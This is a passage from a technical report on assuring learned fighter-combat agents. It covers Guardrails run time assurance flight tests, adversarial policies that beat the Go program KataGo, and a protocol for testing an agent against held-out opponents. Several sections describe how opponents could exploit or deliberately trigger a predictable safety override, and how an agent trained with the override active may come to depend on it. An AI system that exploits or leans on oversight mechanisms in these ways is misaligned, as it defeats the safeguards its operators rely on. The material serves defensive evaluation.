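Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, use a k of 0.1 per second. An aircraft 1,000 feet from the boundary may then approach it at no more than 100 feet per second, and at 100 feet it may approach at no more than 10. The permitted speed falls to zero at the boundary, so an aircraft that obeys the rule never crosses it. The filter finds the closest permitted command to the one the agent requested:

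minimise over u: ‖u − u_agent‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −k h

If the agent's command already satisfies the rule, the filter leaves it alone.

The choice of k sets the margin. With a k of 0.1, a fighter flying straight at the boundary at 450 knots reaches its permitted approach speed 7,600 feet away. A larger k would let it get closer, but it would then have to turn more sharply, perhaps more sharply than it can. Molnar and colleagues put no limit on the size of a command in their formulas. They tuned the settings until the commands looked reasonable in simulation, but this doesn't guarantee that the commands will always be reasonable.

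Their work also shows how a correct formula can produce useless commands. An aircraft's controls do not change its position directly, so the team first built a barrier from position and velocity. In simulation, this version avoided another aircraft by accelerating and climbing. But it could not command a roll, which an aircraft needs in order to turn. When the aircraft flew towards a vertical boundary, the filter slowed it until it stopped in mid-air. The team fixed this by adding the rate of turn to the barrier, and the aircraft then banked away from the boundary.

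### How Guardrails works

Guardrails, which Singletary and colleagues tested on the X-62A, changes commands gradually, as a filter does. Like Auto GCAS, it also relies on a specific manoeuvre that the aircraft can fly.

The designers first write each limit as a function of the aircraft's state x. For a height limit, h is the aircraft's height minus the minimum. For several limits, once they are on a common scale, h is the smallest of the separate values:

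h(x) = min{ h₁(x), h₂(x), … }

A positive h means that the aircraft is inside its limits now, but it may already be too late to stay there. An aircraft at 7,000 feet in the 50-degree dive described above is still 2,000 feet above a 5,000-foot limit, but the pull-up needs 2,100 feet. Guardrails therefore simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state and calculates a second number:

h_I(x) = min{ lowest value of h during the manoeuvre, h_b at the end of it }

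The value h_b is zero or more if the manoeuvre ends in a state where the aircraft can remain safe. With the pull-up as the backup manoeuvre, h_I is about −100 feet for the aircraft at 7,000 feet and about +900 feet for one in the same dive at 8,000 feet. The safe set consists of the states where h_I is zero or more, from which the backup manoeuvre still works.

Guardrails then mixes the agent's command with the backup command:

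u = (1 − λ)·u_agent + λ·u_backup

λ = exp(−β·max(0, h_I))

The constant β determines how close to the limit the backup takes effect. Suppose β is 0.01 per foot, the agent commands 1 g and the backup manoeuvre needs 3.9 g.

| Clearance during the simulated backup manoeuvre (h_I) | Share of the backup command (λ) | Load commanded |
|---|---|---|
| 300 feet | 5% | 1.1 g |
| 100 feet | 37% | 2.1 g |
| 0 feet | 100% | 3.9 g |

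The aircraft can leave the safe set only by passing through its edge, where h_I is zero. At the edge λ is 1, so the agent's command has no effect and the aircraft flies the backup manoeuvre. By definition, that manoeuvre stays within every limit and ends somewhere safe. A moment later, the rest of the manoeuvre still meets those conditions, so the aircraft is still in the set. The mixture changes continuously, which rules out a jump across the edge. This reasoning holds whatever the agent commands, so engineers do not have to understand the policy to use it.

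The blend also needs less computation than a filter based on the same simulation, because it uses only the value of h_I, while the filter would have to work out how h_I changes with every part of the aircraft's state. But λ depends on the aircraft's state and not on the agent's command, so near a limit the blend weakens a command to turn away just as much as a command to continue towards it. In the flight tests, λ fell quickly once the aircraft began to move away from the limit.

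The backup manoeuvre in those tests was a level turn of 180 degrees, in whichever direction was shorter. It takes the aircraft away from an airspace boundary and holds its height, so it serves the upper and lower height limits as well. For a bank angle φ:

load = 1 / cos φ

radius = v² / (g tan φ)

rate of turn = g tan φ / v

At 200 metres per second (about 390 knots) and 75 degrees of bank, the load is about 3.9 g and the turn radius is about 1.1 kilometres. The aircraft turns at 10.5 degrees per second, so a 180-degree turn takes about 17 seconds. If it is heading straight for the boundary, it moves one radius closer before it is flying parallel to it. The turn must therefore start at least 1.1 kilometres away, plus up to 200 metres for each second the aircraft takes to roll into the bank. At 450 knots and the same bank, the radius grows to about 1.5 kilometres.

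### A pilot tries to break the limits

The X-62A carried Guardrails on five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot flew 14 test points, many of them deliberate attempts to break a limit. Singletary and colleagues report that Guardrails completed all 14.

| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard, asking for far more than 4 g | The command stayed within the limits, but the measured load overshot by fractions of a g |
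| Height between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the upper limit, then descend through the lower one | The aircraft stayed between them, with mild oscillation |
| Airspace boundary | Flew straight at the boundary, then kept trying to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the boundary and stayed inside |
| Boundary and minimum height | Approached both at once, about 5 degrees nose-down | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up |
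| Boundary, minimum height and load | Made repeated attempts over ten minutes | The aircraft stayed inside the boundary and above the minimum height, with slight load overshoots |

In one combined test, the pilot rolled from one steep bank to a steep bank on the other side and turned hard back towards the boundary with the nose down. As the aircraft reached its minimum height, the pilot pulled up sharply. Guardrails allowed the pull-up but limited the command to 4 g, and still kept the aircraft from crossing the boundary.

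The overshoots happened because Guardrails limited the commanded load rather than the actual load, and the real controls followed commands less closely than the model's did. Singletary and colleagues suggest setting the command limit slightly lower or using a better model. Exceeding 4 g by a fraction of a g is unlikely to harm an F-16, but the same error could matter near a structural limit or for a pilot close to blacking out. The load limit addresses part of the blackout hazard by stopping the agent from holding a pull that the safety pilot cannot bear, but it does not recover the aircraft if the pilot blacks out anyway.

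The blend caused the oscillation. When the pilot pushed down near the minimum height, λ rose and the backup command lifted the aircraft. λ then fell, the pilot's command had more influence again, and the aircraft sank. A stronger blend or a sharper backup manoeuvre would reduce the oscillation, but the team chose to leave the pilot more control.

These tests are good evidence that the method works on a real fighter, but weaker evidence that it works with a learned agent, because a person gave the commands. The proof covers commands from either source, but only for the simplified aircraft in the model. The learned agent PHANG-MAN sent new commands 50 times a second, far faster than anyone can move a stick. Commands that alternate rapidly might excite parts of the aircraft's response that the model omits.

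The starting conditions were also mild for a dogfight. The backup turn assumes that the aircraft is upright, with less than 90 degrees of bank, but aircraft in a dogfight are often upside down. Auto GCAS rolls the aircraft upright first. Guardrails would need a similar step, and the simulation would have to allow for the height lost in the roll.

### Learned controllers under supervision

Molnar and colleagues put a neural network under run time assurance in simulation, using a detailed model of the X-62A built from flight data. The network, trained by reinforcement learning, held a given height, heading and speed. When the X-62A's course led towards another aircraft, the filter changed the network's commands so that the X-62A flew round it.

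The filter used a much simpler model of flight than the simulator, so this test shows that it can tolerate some error in its model. But the team demonstrated only one encounter, after tuning the settings to keep load, angle of attack and other quantities within their limits. The network's task was to fly straight and level. A dogfighting agent would keep steering back towards the other aircraft, so the filter would have to intervene repeatedly.

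In April 2026, the Test Pilot School's HAVE HOLIDAYS programme took a step towards supervising agents in real flight. Kohler reports that the programme installed an outside developer's autonomous agent on the X-62A and tested improved safety rules meant to stop autonomous aircraft from breaking user-set limits. This arrangement would let a programme write the operating limits once and apply them to agents from several companies. Kohler does not report what the limits were, how often the rules intervened or whether the agent ever reached the limits, so HAVE HOLIDAYS adds little evidence about how well the rules work.

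### When the model is wrong

The proof behind Guardrails applies to a model in which the aircraft is a single point with no angle of attack, flying through still air, and its roll and load follow commands with a simple lag. The model also leaves out changes in speed, which are central to a dogfight. A hard turn slows the aircraft, and the radius of the backup turn depends on the square of the speed. The test team saw rapid losses of speed on some flights, and Singletary and colleagues propose adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent them.

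One defence of simple models is that engineers have used them to keep drones, four-legged robots and hopping robots safe, and that theory supports practical guarantees for the full machine when the model captures the motion that matters. This is a fair defence of the method, but someone still has to measure how far a particular aircraft's real backup manoeuvre differs from the simulated one across the speeds, loads and attitudes of a dogfight. If the real turn is up to 100 metres wider than the simulated one, the boundary in the software should be at least 100 metres inside the real boundary.

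The guarantee also assumes that the equipment Guardrails relies on works. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* traces the crash of an uncrewed jet in April 2026 to a fault in a newly designed autopilot. Such a fault can still cause the loss of an aircraft when the run time assurance system sends the autopilot perfect commands. Wrong position data could be just as dangerous, because h_I would then be calculated for the wrong position.

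### An opponent who moves

Guardrails can simulate a 17-second turn near an airspace boundary because the boundary doesn't move. No prediction of the opponent's path will be reliable for that long, because an F-16 turning at 20 degrees per second can fly a complete circle in 18 seconds.

An aircraft's position is hard to predict even a second or two ahead. An F-16 pulling 9 g can be about 145 feet from its expected position after one second and about 575 feet after two. To guarantee 500 feet of separation without reacting during those two seconds, the agent would have to plan to pass at least 1,075 feet from the expected position.

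A head-on approach is worse. Suppose two fighters are on a collision course, each at 450 knots, and the agent may pull no more than 4 g. It needs about 2.8 seconds to move 500 feet to one side, so it must start turning when the aircraft are about 4,300 feet apart. This assumes the opponent flies straight. An opponent who turns the same way just as hard can keep the two aircraft on a collision course, so no backup manoeuvre can guarantee separation.

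The collision tests so far avoid this problem. Molnar and colleagues' formulas take the other aircraft's path as given, as did the plan for the Have Leash formation test. In their listed example, the other aircraft flies in a straight line. The aircraft must stay at least 30 metres (about 100 feet) apart, a fifth of the Navy's training minimum.

Singletary and colleagues leave collision avoidance to future work, for which they propose a backup manoeuvre that dodges the other aircraft, with the distance between the two included in h. In a test programme, engineers could use the training rules to limit what the opponent may do. If the F-16 pilot agrees not to turn towards the agent inside a certain distance, the simulation needs to cover only the manoeuvres the pilot may still make. The safety case must record this rule as an assumption that does not hold in combat, because an enemy pilot will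 not have agreed to it.

Lockheed Martin and the US government have also developed Auto ACAS, which manoeuvres fighters automatically to prevent mid-air collisions in training. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 2015 test called Have Raider, in which the aircraft now known as the X-62A carried Auto ACAS, but the system only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding collisions. Taking the same cautious approach with a dogfighting agent would show, before anyone relied on the system, how often it would interrupt a fight.

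### What a margin costs

Every margin restricts how the agent can fight. Under the 4 g limit in the Guardrails tests, for example, an aircraft at 450 knots turns at about 9.4 degrees per second and takes 38 seconds to complete a level circle. An F-16 without this limit can sustain about 14 degrees per second and complete the circle in 26 seconds, so it would soon be behind the agent. The limit suited a test of the safeguard, but a fight flown under it would be a poor measure of the agent's skill.

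Height and airspace margins have similar drawbacks. Singletary and colleagues found that Guardrails began to intervene relatively far from the minimum height, and they list this as something to improve. Combining limits can add further margin. Molnar and colleagues merge several barriers into one smooth function with a formula that can understate the true clearance. With three limits and the settings they use, the error can reach 157 metres, slightly more than the 500-foot separation minimum. Guardrails avoids this error by using the smallest barrier value directly.

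Designers can reduce how much these limits interfere with the agent in several ways. Auto GCAS acts at the last instant, so it rarely interferes with a pilot who is flying well. Singletary and colleagues suggest better backup manoeuvres and a more carefully tuned blend for Guardrails. A programme could also begin with wide margins and narrow them as flights show how closely the real aircraft follows the model. Each of these measures changes the operating limits in the safety case, so each needs its own evidence.

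Developers can also train the agent with run time assurance active, which Hobbs and colleagues say can keep exploration safe. The agent can then learn tactics that work within the margins, but it may also learn to depend on the override. If a dive always ends in an automatic pull-up, the agent has no reason to learn to stop diving. Penalizing each intervention would discourage this dependence, and testers could check for it by running the agent in simulation with the override switched off.

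A predictable override may also help an opponent. A pilot who learns that the agent's aircraft always rolls level and pulls up at a certain height could lead it down, wait above and behind, and aim where the pull-up will take it. Banger tried to use the ground against Falco in 2020, although Falco stayed above the limit without an override. A collision safeguard could be worse, because an opponent could force the agent to give way at every merge by flying straight at it.

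This is a prediction, since none of these tests included an opponent trying to exploit the safeguard. Designers could respond by having Guardrails choose among several backup manoeuvres, or by blending less so that the agent keeps more control near a limit. More manoeuvres would make the override harder to predict, but engineers would have to verify each one. In practice fights, a programme can accept the weakness and record which fights the override affected. Before the agent is used in combat, skilled pilots would need to study the override and try to beat it.

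Run time assurance also does not check the agent's tactics or its choice of targets. Hobbs and colleagues deliberately assign the mission to the learned controller and safety to the safeguard. Guardrails monitors position, height, attitude, roll rate and load, so an agent could lose every fight or attack a friendly aircraft without coming near a limit on any of them. Engineers could add a rule that blocks weapon release outside an assigned area, because they can measure the aircraft's position, but they have no comparable way to measure whether a target is lawful.

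## Testing against opponents the agent has not met

Evidence of an agent's fighting skill has to come from fights, and developers usually report it as a win rate. A win rate measures how the agent performs against a particular opponent. It helps predict results against a new opponent only if that opponent fights like those already tested, and an enemy will look for ways to fight differently.

### How an average hides a weakness

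Suppose policy A beats policy B in 70% of fights, B beats policy C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. Games in which this can happen, such as rock-paper-scissors, are called non-transitive.

| Win rate of | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

All three look average against the group. But an enemy who knows the next fight is against A can send C and win 70% of the time. C is the best response to A within this group, meaning the policy that does best against A.

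Exploitability measures how much a policy loses to its best response:

exploitability of π = v − min over σ: W(π, σ)

Here W(π, σ) is the win rate of policy π against opponent σ, and v is the win rate that perfect play could guarantee against any opponent. v is 50% if the two aircraft are identical, the start is even and a draw counts as half a win. With only these three policies available, A's exploitability is 50 − 30 = 20 percentage points.

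A side could remove this weakness by choosing A, B or C at random before each fight, with equal chances. Against A, the mixture wins (50 + 30 + 70)/3 = 50% of the time, and the result is the same against B and C. But a fourth policy, D, that beat each of the three in 80% of fights would also beat the mixture in 80%, and the table doesn't show whether such a policy exists.

In a real dogfight, σ covers every possible way of flying the other aircraft, so nobody can calculate the minimum. Tests can only give a lower bound on exploitability. If one opponent wins 70% of even fights against the agent, exploitability is at least 20 points, but no number of victories over other opponents can establish an upper bound. A policy that always beats nineteen opponents and always loses to a twentieth has an average win rate of 95%, but a well-informed enemy will fly like the twentieth.

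### PHANG-MAN's opponents

To prepare PHANG-MAN for varied opponents, Pope and colleagues at Lockheed Martin trained it against thirty of them as well as against itself. Training began with easy, scripted opponents. Once the agent was winning more often than it lost, the team added earlier versions of PHANG-MAN, its component policies flying alone, and imitations of rival teams' agents. The software then chose harder opponents more often, but gave each one at least 0.2% and at most 11.7% of the fights. In a run of 20,000 fights, the agent would therefore meet even its easiest opponent about 40 times, so it would be less likely to forget how to beat that opponent.

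To choose a version for the final, the team had each candidate fight 100 times against each of three opponents: Agent 1 (an early PHANG-MAN) and the conservative and aggressive shooter policies. The candidates flew both sides of every starting position. The table gives wins and losses for five of the thirteen versions; the remaining fights were draws.

| Version | Against Agent 1 | Against the conservative shooter | Against the aggressive shooter | Total wins minus losses |
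|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58–18 | 49–42 | 50–45 | 52 |
| 2 | 56–18 | 46–45 | 56–39 | 56 |
| 9b | 64–15 | 62–26 | 65–16 | 134 |
| 10 | 58–15 | 38–26 | 54–18 | 91 |
| 11b | 61–14 | 61–18 | 62–26 | 126 |

The results depend heavily on the opponent's style. Versions 9b and 10 performed similarly against Agent 1, with 64 and 58 wins, but against the conservative shooter 9b won 62 fights and version 10 won only 38. Version 11b did better than 9b against the conservative shooter and worse against the aggressive one. Pope and colleagues also found that no component policy was best against every opponent and from every starting position.

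A reviewer should question the first entry, in which Agent 1 beats Agent 1 by 58 to 18. An agent that fights an identical copy from both sides of each starting position should win and lose about equally often, and this gap is far too large to be due to chance. Perhaps the opponent was an earlier snapshot of Agent 1 or ran with different settings. Whatever the cause, a version that scores about 58–18 in that column is not necessarily better than Agent 1.

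The team entered 9b because it had the highest total. The team had picked the three evaluation opponents for their resemblance to rivals' earlier agents, but all three were Lockheed's own work. Two were the same kinds of policy that 9b contained, and the training pool had included earlier versions and component policies like these. None of the three was a held-out opponent, meaning one that developers keep out of training and use only for testing. Version 9b won 64% of its 300 evaluation fights and lost 19%, then won only 4 of 20 against Heron's agent in the final. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the final used only neutral starts and the evaluation did not, but nothing in the evaluation results suggested such a heavy defeat.

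Human opponents change as they learn. In *AI Pilot Defeats Human in DARPA Fighter Combat Simulation*, Behr reports that Banger survived longer in each successive fight with Heron's agent. Five fights are too few to establish a trend. But a pilot who has already fought an agent four times is a harder opponent than one meeting it for the first time, and a single total for the match does not show this difference.

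### Superhuman Go programs and their weak opponents

The clearest evidence about exploitability comes from the board game Go, in which the best programs are far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, which had learned by self-play. The adversaries could make only legal moves but could practise against an exact copy of KataGo. The best one won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

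The adversary beats KataGo, which can beat professionals, but it is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. This is the same cycle as in the worked example, with much wider margins.

People could copy the adversary's winning approach. A Go expert on the team studied its games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The adversary itself won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against. Those rates are low, but an ordinary player who loses to amateurs would expect to win no games against either program.

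In response to these first attacks, KataGo's developers added positions from them to its training in December 2022, and the original adversary soon won almost no games. When Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved program, its win rate recovered to 47%.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then examined three defences in more depth: KataGo's method of training on examples of the attack, alternating attack and defence for nine rounds, and building a new program with a different type of neural network. The table shows how adversaries trained against each defended program performed. The last column shows how much the defender searched through possible continuations before each move. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

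| Defence | Adversary's win rate | Defender's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
| Training on examples, December 2023 version | 27% | 65,536 |
| Training on examples, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4% | 4,096 |
| Different type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

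The drop from 81% to 4% was measured with only one adversary, so it does not show that the nine-round defence is strong in general when the program has more time to compute. A different adversary, from the last of the nine rounds, still won 42% of games when the defender used 65,536 steps.

The programs trained on known attacks defended well against them, and Tseng and colleagues found that this kind of defence took few resources compared with developing the attack. New adversaries still beat these programs, sometimes with very little training. One won 81% of games after training with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. Most of the new attacks exploited the same misjudgement, with slight changes that made little difference to a human player. Another adversary found a different weakness, and a human expert learned to use that one too, according to the project's website, *Adversarial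 policies in Go*.

The most recent network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the figures may not describe the current KataGo. Either way, a reviewer who tested the defended programs only against the original adversary would have passed them without learning whether their defences worked against new attacks.

### Whether this applies to aircraft

A dogfighting agent has two advantages over a Go program. First, physics limits what its opponent can do. A fighter pilot cannot turn faster than the wings permit or gain energy from nowhere, whereas a Go player can build any position that legal moves allow, however strange. Second, a weakness in the policy matters only if an opponent can steer the fight into it.

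The other advantage is that an enemy gets few attempts to beat the agent. Developers could train the Go adversaries for as many games as they wanted, but a pilot who tries a new tactic against an armed agent and fails may be shot down.

Physics does not fully protect a learned agent from adversarial opponents. In an experiment by Adam Gleave and others, which Wang and colleagues later built on, trained adversaries beat simulated robots that had learned physical contests through self-play. Wang and colleagues note that an adversary in such settings can often win by causing only small changes in its victim's actions. A dogfight is similar, because a small error in aim or timing at the merge can decide it.

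An enemy could also get around the limit on attempts. One who stole the software could practise against it in a simulator. One without it might build an imitation from recordings of past fights and train an adversary against that. The Go results give some idea of how well this would work, since the adversary won a few games against programs it had never met and a person learned the approach from game records. Aircraft that run the same version also share the same weaknesses, so a trick that beats one could keep working against the rest of the fleet until the next update. A trick that beats one human pilot may fail against the next, because pilots differ from one another.

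A dogfighting agent also lacks look-ahead search, the defence that helped Go programs most. More search generally reduced the adversaries' win rates. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 test games to the strongest adversary, even with a rule added to block an earlier attack. PHANG-MAN must send 50 commands a second, and its networks produce each one without searching ahead.

*Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz, 2026) studies a problem closer to air combat, in which one small drone learns to catch another in a net while the other learns to escape. During training, the pursuer became good at catching a predictable target, failed when the target learned something new, and then adapted. This cycle repeated several times. The scores eventually levelled off, which the researchers took as a sign that the pair was approaching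 an equilibrium. But stable scores between two agents that train only against each other do not show how well either would do against an opponent it has not met.

Gavin and colleagues also used two hand-written targets in their simulated tests. One hovered in place, and the other steered away from the pursuer and the walls. Simple opponents like these belong in any test set, because an agent trained only against a skilled opponent may have little experience of them.

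On this evidence, dogfighting agents probably have weaknesses of the same kind. Nobody outside the programmes knows how much effort an enemy would need to find one. Pope and colleagues report no test in which anyone trained an adversary specifically against PHANG-MAN.

### Recent tests in air combat

Sun and Tan (2026), in *BVR Sim*, trained a policy for one-on-one combat in the F-16 only, then tested it in the F-16 and four other aircraft types. The table shows how often the policy won in 960 fights with each type. These are simulated results for combat beyond visual range (BVR).

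| Aircraft flown | Policy trained on the F-16 only | Same policy, with the F-16's controller settings | Policy trained on all five types | Rule-based policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8% | 53.1% | 65.9% | 31.9% |
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% | 52.9% | 3.8% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% | 33.5% | 11.4% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% | 77.1% | 44.3% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% | 47.1% | 8.8% |

The policy won an average of 45.5% of its fights across the four unfamiliar aircraft types, but the rates ranged from 22% to 80%, so the average is a poor guide to any one type. In this simulator, the policy chooses a heading, height and speed, and a conventional controller moves the control surfaces. The policy averaged 45.5% when each aircraft had a controller set up for its type, but only 13.2% when the controller kept the F-16's settings.

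The lower figure may better indicate the risk for an agent like PHANG-MAN, which moves the control surfaces itself and has no separate controller for engineers to adjust. Only the agent's own aircraft was unfamiliar in this experiment. The opponent followed the same fixed rules throughout, so the experiment does not show how the policy would do against a new opponent.

*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2026), another BVR study, covers fights between pairs of aircraft and discusses how a win rate can mislead. One version of the agent trained only against opponents of fixed difficulty. It had a high win rate, which the paper attributes mainly to overfitting, meaning that the agent had learned to beat one strategy rather than to fight well in general. The main agent trained against a changing pool of up to 50 opponents. To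 test how well it generalised, Li, Liu and Gao ran 1,000 fights against each of several agents trained with other algorithms. This is a better test than more fights against the training pool, but those agents had learned in the same simulator and had faced opponents from the same curriculum.

*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes four levels of training for combat within visual range, ending with a league. At the third level, each policy fights itself. At the fourth, it fights opponents drawn at random from the third-level policies, and the paper reports that this improved its skill further. But these opponents all came from the same training process, so beating them would be little evidence of how the agent would perform against an unfamiliar opponent.

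### Remedies and what they leave open

The most common remedy is a larger and more varied population of training opponents. In a later study of net-carrying drones, Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, kept frozen copies of earlier opponents in a growing pool. Half the training fights were against the latest opponent. For the rest, the software chose opponent e with a probability proportional to:

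(1 − s)²

Here s is the agent's score against that opponent, from 0 to 1. An opponent against which the agent scores 0.5 appears 25 times as often as one against which it scores 0.9. In simulation, agents trained this way coped better with different styles of opponent. However, an opponent the agent beats almost perfectly nearly disappears from training, so the agent could forget how to beat it. PHANG-MAN's minimum of 0.2% guards against this.

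A pool of an agent's earlier versions may be less varied than its size suggests. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that opponents produced by self-play share similar habits. The racing agent in that study therefore met its earlier versions in only three-quarters of its training races, and the rest of its opponents came from a league of 20 policies trained in other ways. Those 20 policies still reflect the designers' ideas of what an opponent might do.

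The ranking method can also remove useful opponents from the pool. Li and colleagues rate each opponent by its win rate against a single rule-based policy. When the pool is full, they tend to discard opponents whose ratings are far from the agent's. But a single rating cannot show that C beats A when A, B and C are equal on average. It would also give a low rating to an opponent that is generally weak but has one trick that beats this agent, like the adversary that beat KataGo.

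An agent can become very strong without training against a population of opponents. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learned an online strategy game by playing only against its current self. This result is a fair reason not to assume that every agent needs a compute-heavy league. It does not show that such an agent is hard to exploit, because KataGo was also superhuman and could still be exploited.

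Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, is a more systematic way to build a population. In the loop that *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) describes, the software starts with a few policies and calculates the mixture of them that no member of the set can exploit. It then trains a new policy to beat that mixture, adds it to the set and calculates again. Starting from A in the worked example, it would find C, then B, which beats C. It would then arrive at the even mixture and start looking for a policy like D.

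PSRO stops when training no longer produces anything that beats the mixture. But according to the paper, the method needs a great deal of data and cannot guarantee a good best response in complex tasks, so the search could miss D even if D exists. The mixture would also be awkward to fly, because an aircraft would have to choose one of several policies at random before each fight, and the safety case would need flight-safety evidence for every one. An enemy who recognised the chosen policy soon after the merge could still respond to it.

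Developers can also train adversaries to find an agent's weaknesses before an enemy does. The adversary's reward determines which weaknesses it will find. Gavin and colleagues gave their drones no reward when the opponent crashed, so that the drones would learn to pursue and escape rather than force a crash. To test flight safety, developers should instead reward the adversary for luring the agent into the ground, across the boundary or within 500 feet of the other aircraft. An adversary rewarded for winning tests the separate claim that the agent fights well.

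The main obstacle is the amount of computing power required. In the nine-round Go experiment, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computing power for attack as for defence, and they call for less computationally demanding ways to generate varied attacks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one possible method, MADRID, which searches for situations in which a policy does badly, without training an adversary. For a dogfight, a similar search might vary the starting heights, speeds, angles and fuel loads. Like PSRO, it can find weaknesses but cannot prove that none remain.

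Held-out human pilots may try things that no developer has thought of, and they can explain afterwards why they tried them. But they are expensive, and pilots who trained at the same schools tend to have the same habits. Training rules also forbid some tactics an enemy might use. In a simulator, pilots can fight many more times and take more risks, but they don't experience the physical strain of real flight. Pilots are no longer held-out opponents once engineers use recordings of their fights to train the agent.

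Finally, software could watch for situations unlike those in training and hand control to a simpler fallback. An alarm based on the agent's confidence would have come too late in the Go games KataGo lost. It typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the decisive loss. A separate monitor could compare the fight with records from training, but each moment of a fight can look ordinary even when the sequence is new.

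In a practice fight, the agent's fallback can be to level off and end the engagement, but in combat, an aircraft that breaks off a turning fight may give the enemy an easy shot from behind. As with run time assurance, an enemy could also learn to trigger the fallback deliberately.

### A test protocol

A reviewer could ask for the following before accepting any claim about fighting skill. The numbers are illustrative, and each programme should agree its own before testing begins.

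1. **Freeze the agent.** The developers record the exact software, network and processor, and change nothing during the tests.
2. **Hold out at least ten opponents.** An independent team selects them and keeps them from the developers. They should include agents from other companies, agents trained with different rewards, and simple opponents that fly straight, circle or move at random.
3. **Check the test itself.** The agent fights an identical copy from both sides of each starting position. If the result is clearly uneven, the testers find out why before they go on.
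4. **Report every pairing.** The results list wins, losses, draws and broken limits for each opponent and type of start, with enough fights to support each figure. The worst result comes first and the average last.
5. **Train at least five new adversaries against the frozen agent.** Each starts from a different point and may use up to 10% of the computing power that went into training the agent. Some earn their reward by winning and others by making the agent break a limit, with run time assurance on and then off. The testers report how the success rate grows with the computing power spent.
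6. **Bring in at least six pilots who have never fought the agent.** They should come from more than one unit. Each flies five fights, studies the recordings and then flies ten more, and the testers report the results fight by fight.
7. **Vary the conditions.** The testers change the delay, sensor errors, fuel and aircraft type across the whole range that the claim covers.
8. **Test the alarm on fights the agent lost.** They record how many seconds of warning it gave, how often it gave false alarms, and what happened after the fallback took over.
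9. **Replace used opponents.** Once the developers have trained against an opponent, it can show only that they fixed a known problem. Any repair needs new adversaries as well as the old ones.

Steps 5 and 6 could support a claim such as this:

> No adversary trained with up to 10% of the computing power used to train version 7 won more than 60% of neutral fights against it. No held-out pilot won more than half of the final five fights.

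This is less impressive than saying version 7 beats human pilots, but it shows a commander how hard the testers tried to beat the agent and how well they did.

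## How much testing is enough, and what retraining undoes

Suppose version 7 of the agent passes a protocol like this one and then flies for months without breaking a limit. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on how long the record is and on whether future flights will resemble the tests.

### What a record without failures proves

Let p be the chance that the agent fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a long clean record unlikely, and by convention statisticians rule out any p that would produce the record less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the 95% upper bound:

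(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 trials this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

| Record, if every trial was clean | Trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Falco's wins over Banger | 5 fights | 45% |
| Guardrails on the X-62A | 14 test points | 19% |
| ACE flights to September 2023 | 21 flights | 13% |
| Auto GCAS pull-ups in development | 1,670 pull-ups | 0.18% |

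For Falco, a failure is a lost fight. An agent that loses 45% of its fights would still win five in a row about one time in twenty, so the 5–0 score does not rule out a loss rate that high.

The 13% bound for ACE is too favorable because it pools flights that differed in task and software. DARPA states in a video that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. The dogfights against a crewed F-16 took place only in September 2023, and how many of the 21 flights included them is unpublished. If six did, the bound for a dogfighting flight would be 39%. The team also kept changing the software, and after one flight without a violation, the bound for a new version is still 95%.

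For a failure rate per hour, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of about 3/T after T hours without a failure. Showing that the rate is below one failure per 100,000 flight hours therefore takes about 300,000 failure-free hours. Ten aircraft each flying 300 hours a year would take 100 years to accumulate them. If one failure occurred, the total required would rise to about 474,000 hours.

These bounds assume that future trials will come from the same mix of situations as the tests, but an enemy chooses the situation. Suppose the agent always fails in one kind of merge, which comes up in one practice fight in 1,000. There is a 74% chance that this merge never comes up in a programme of 300 fights. The testers would then report a failure rate below 1%, which is true for opponents like theirs but not for an enemy who seeks out that merge. A clean record is therefore better evidence about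 practice fights than about combat, because training rules and a known group of pilots keep the mix of situations in practice fairly stable.

### Butler and Finelli's objection

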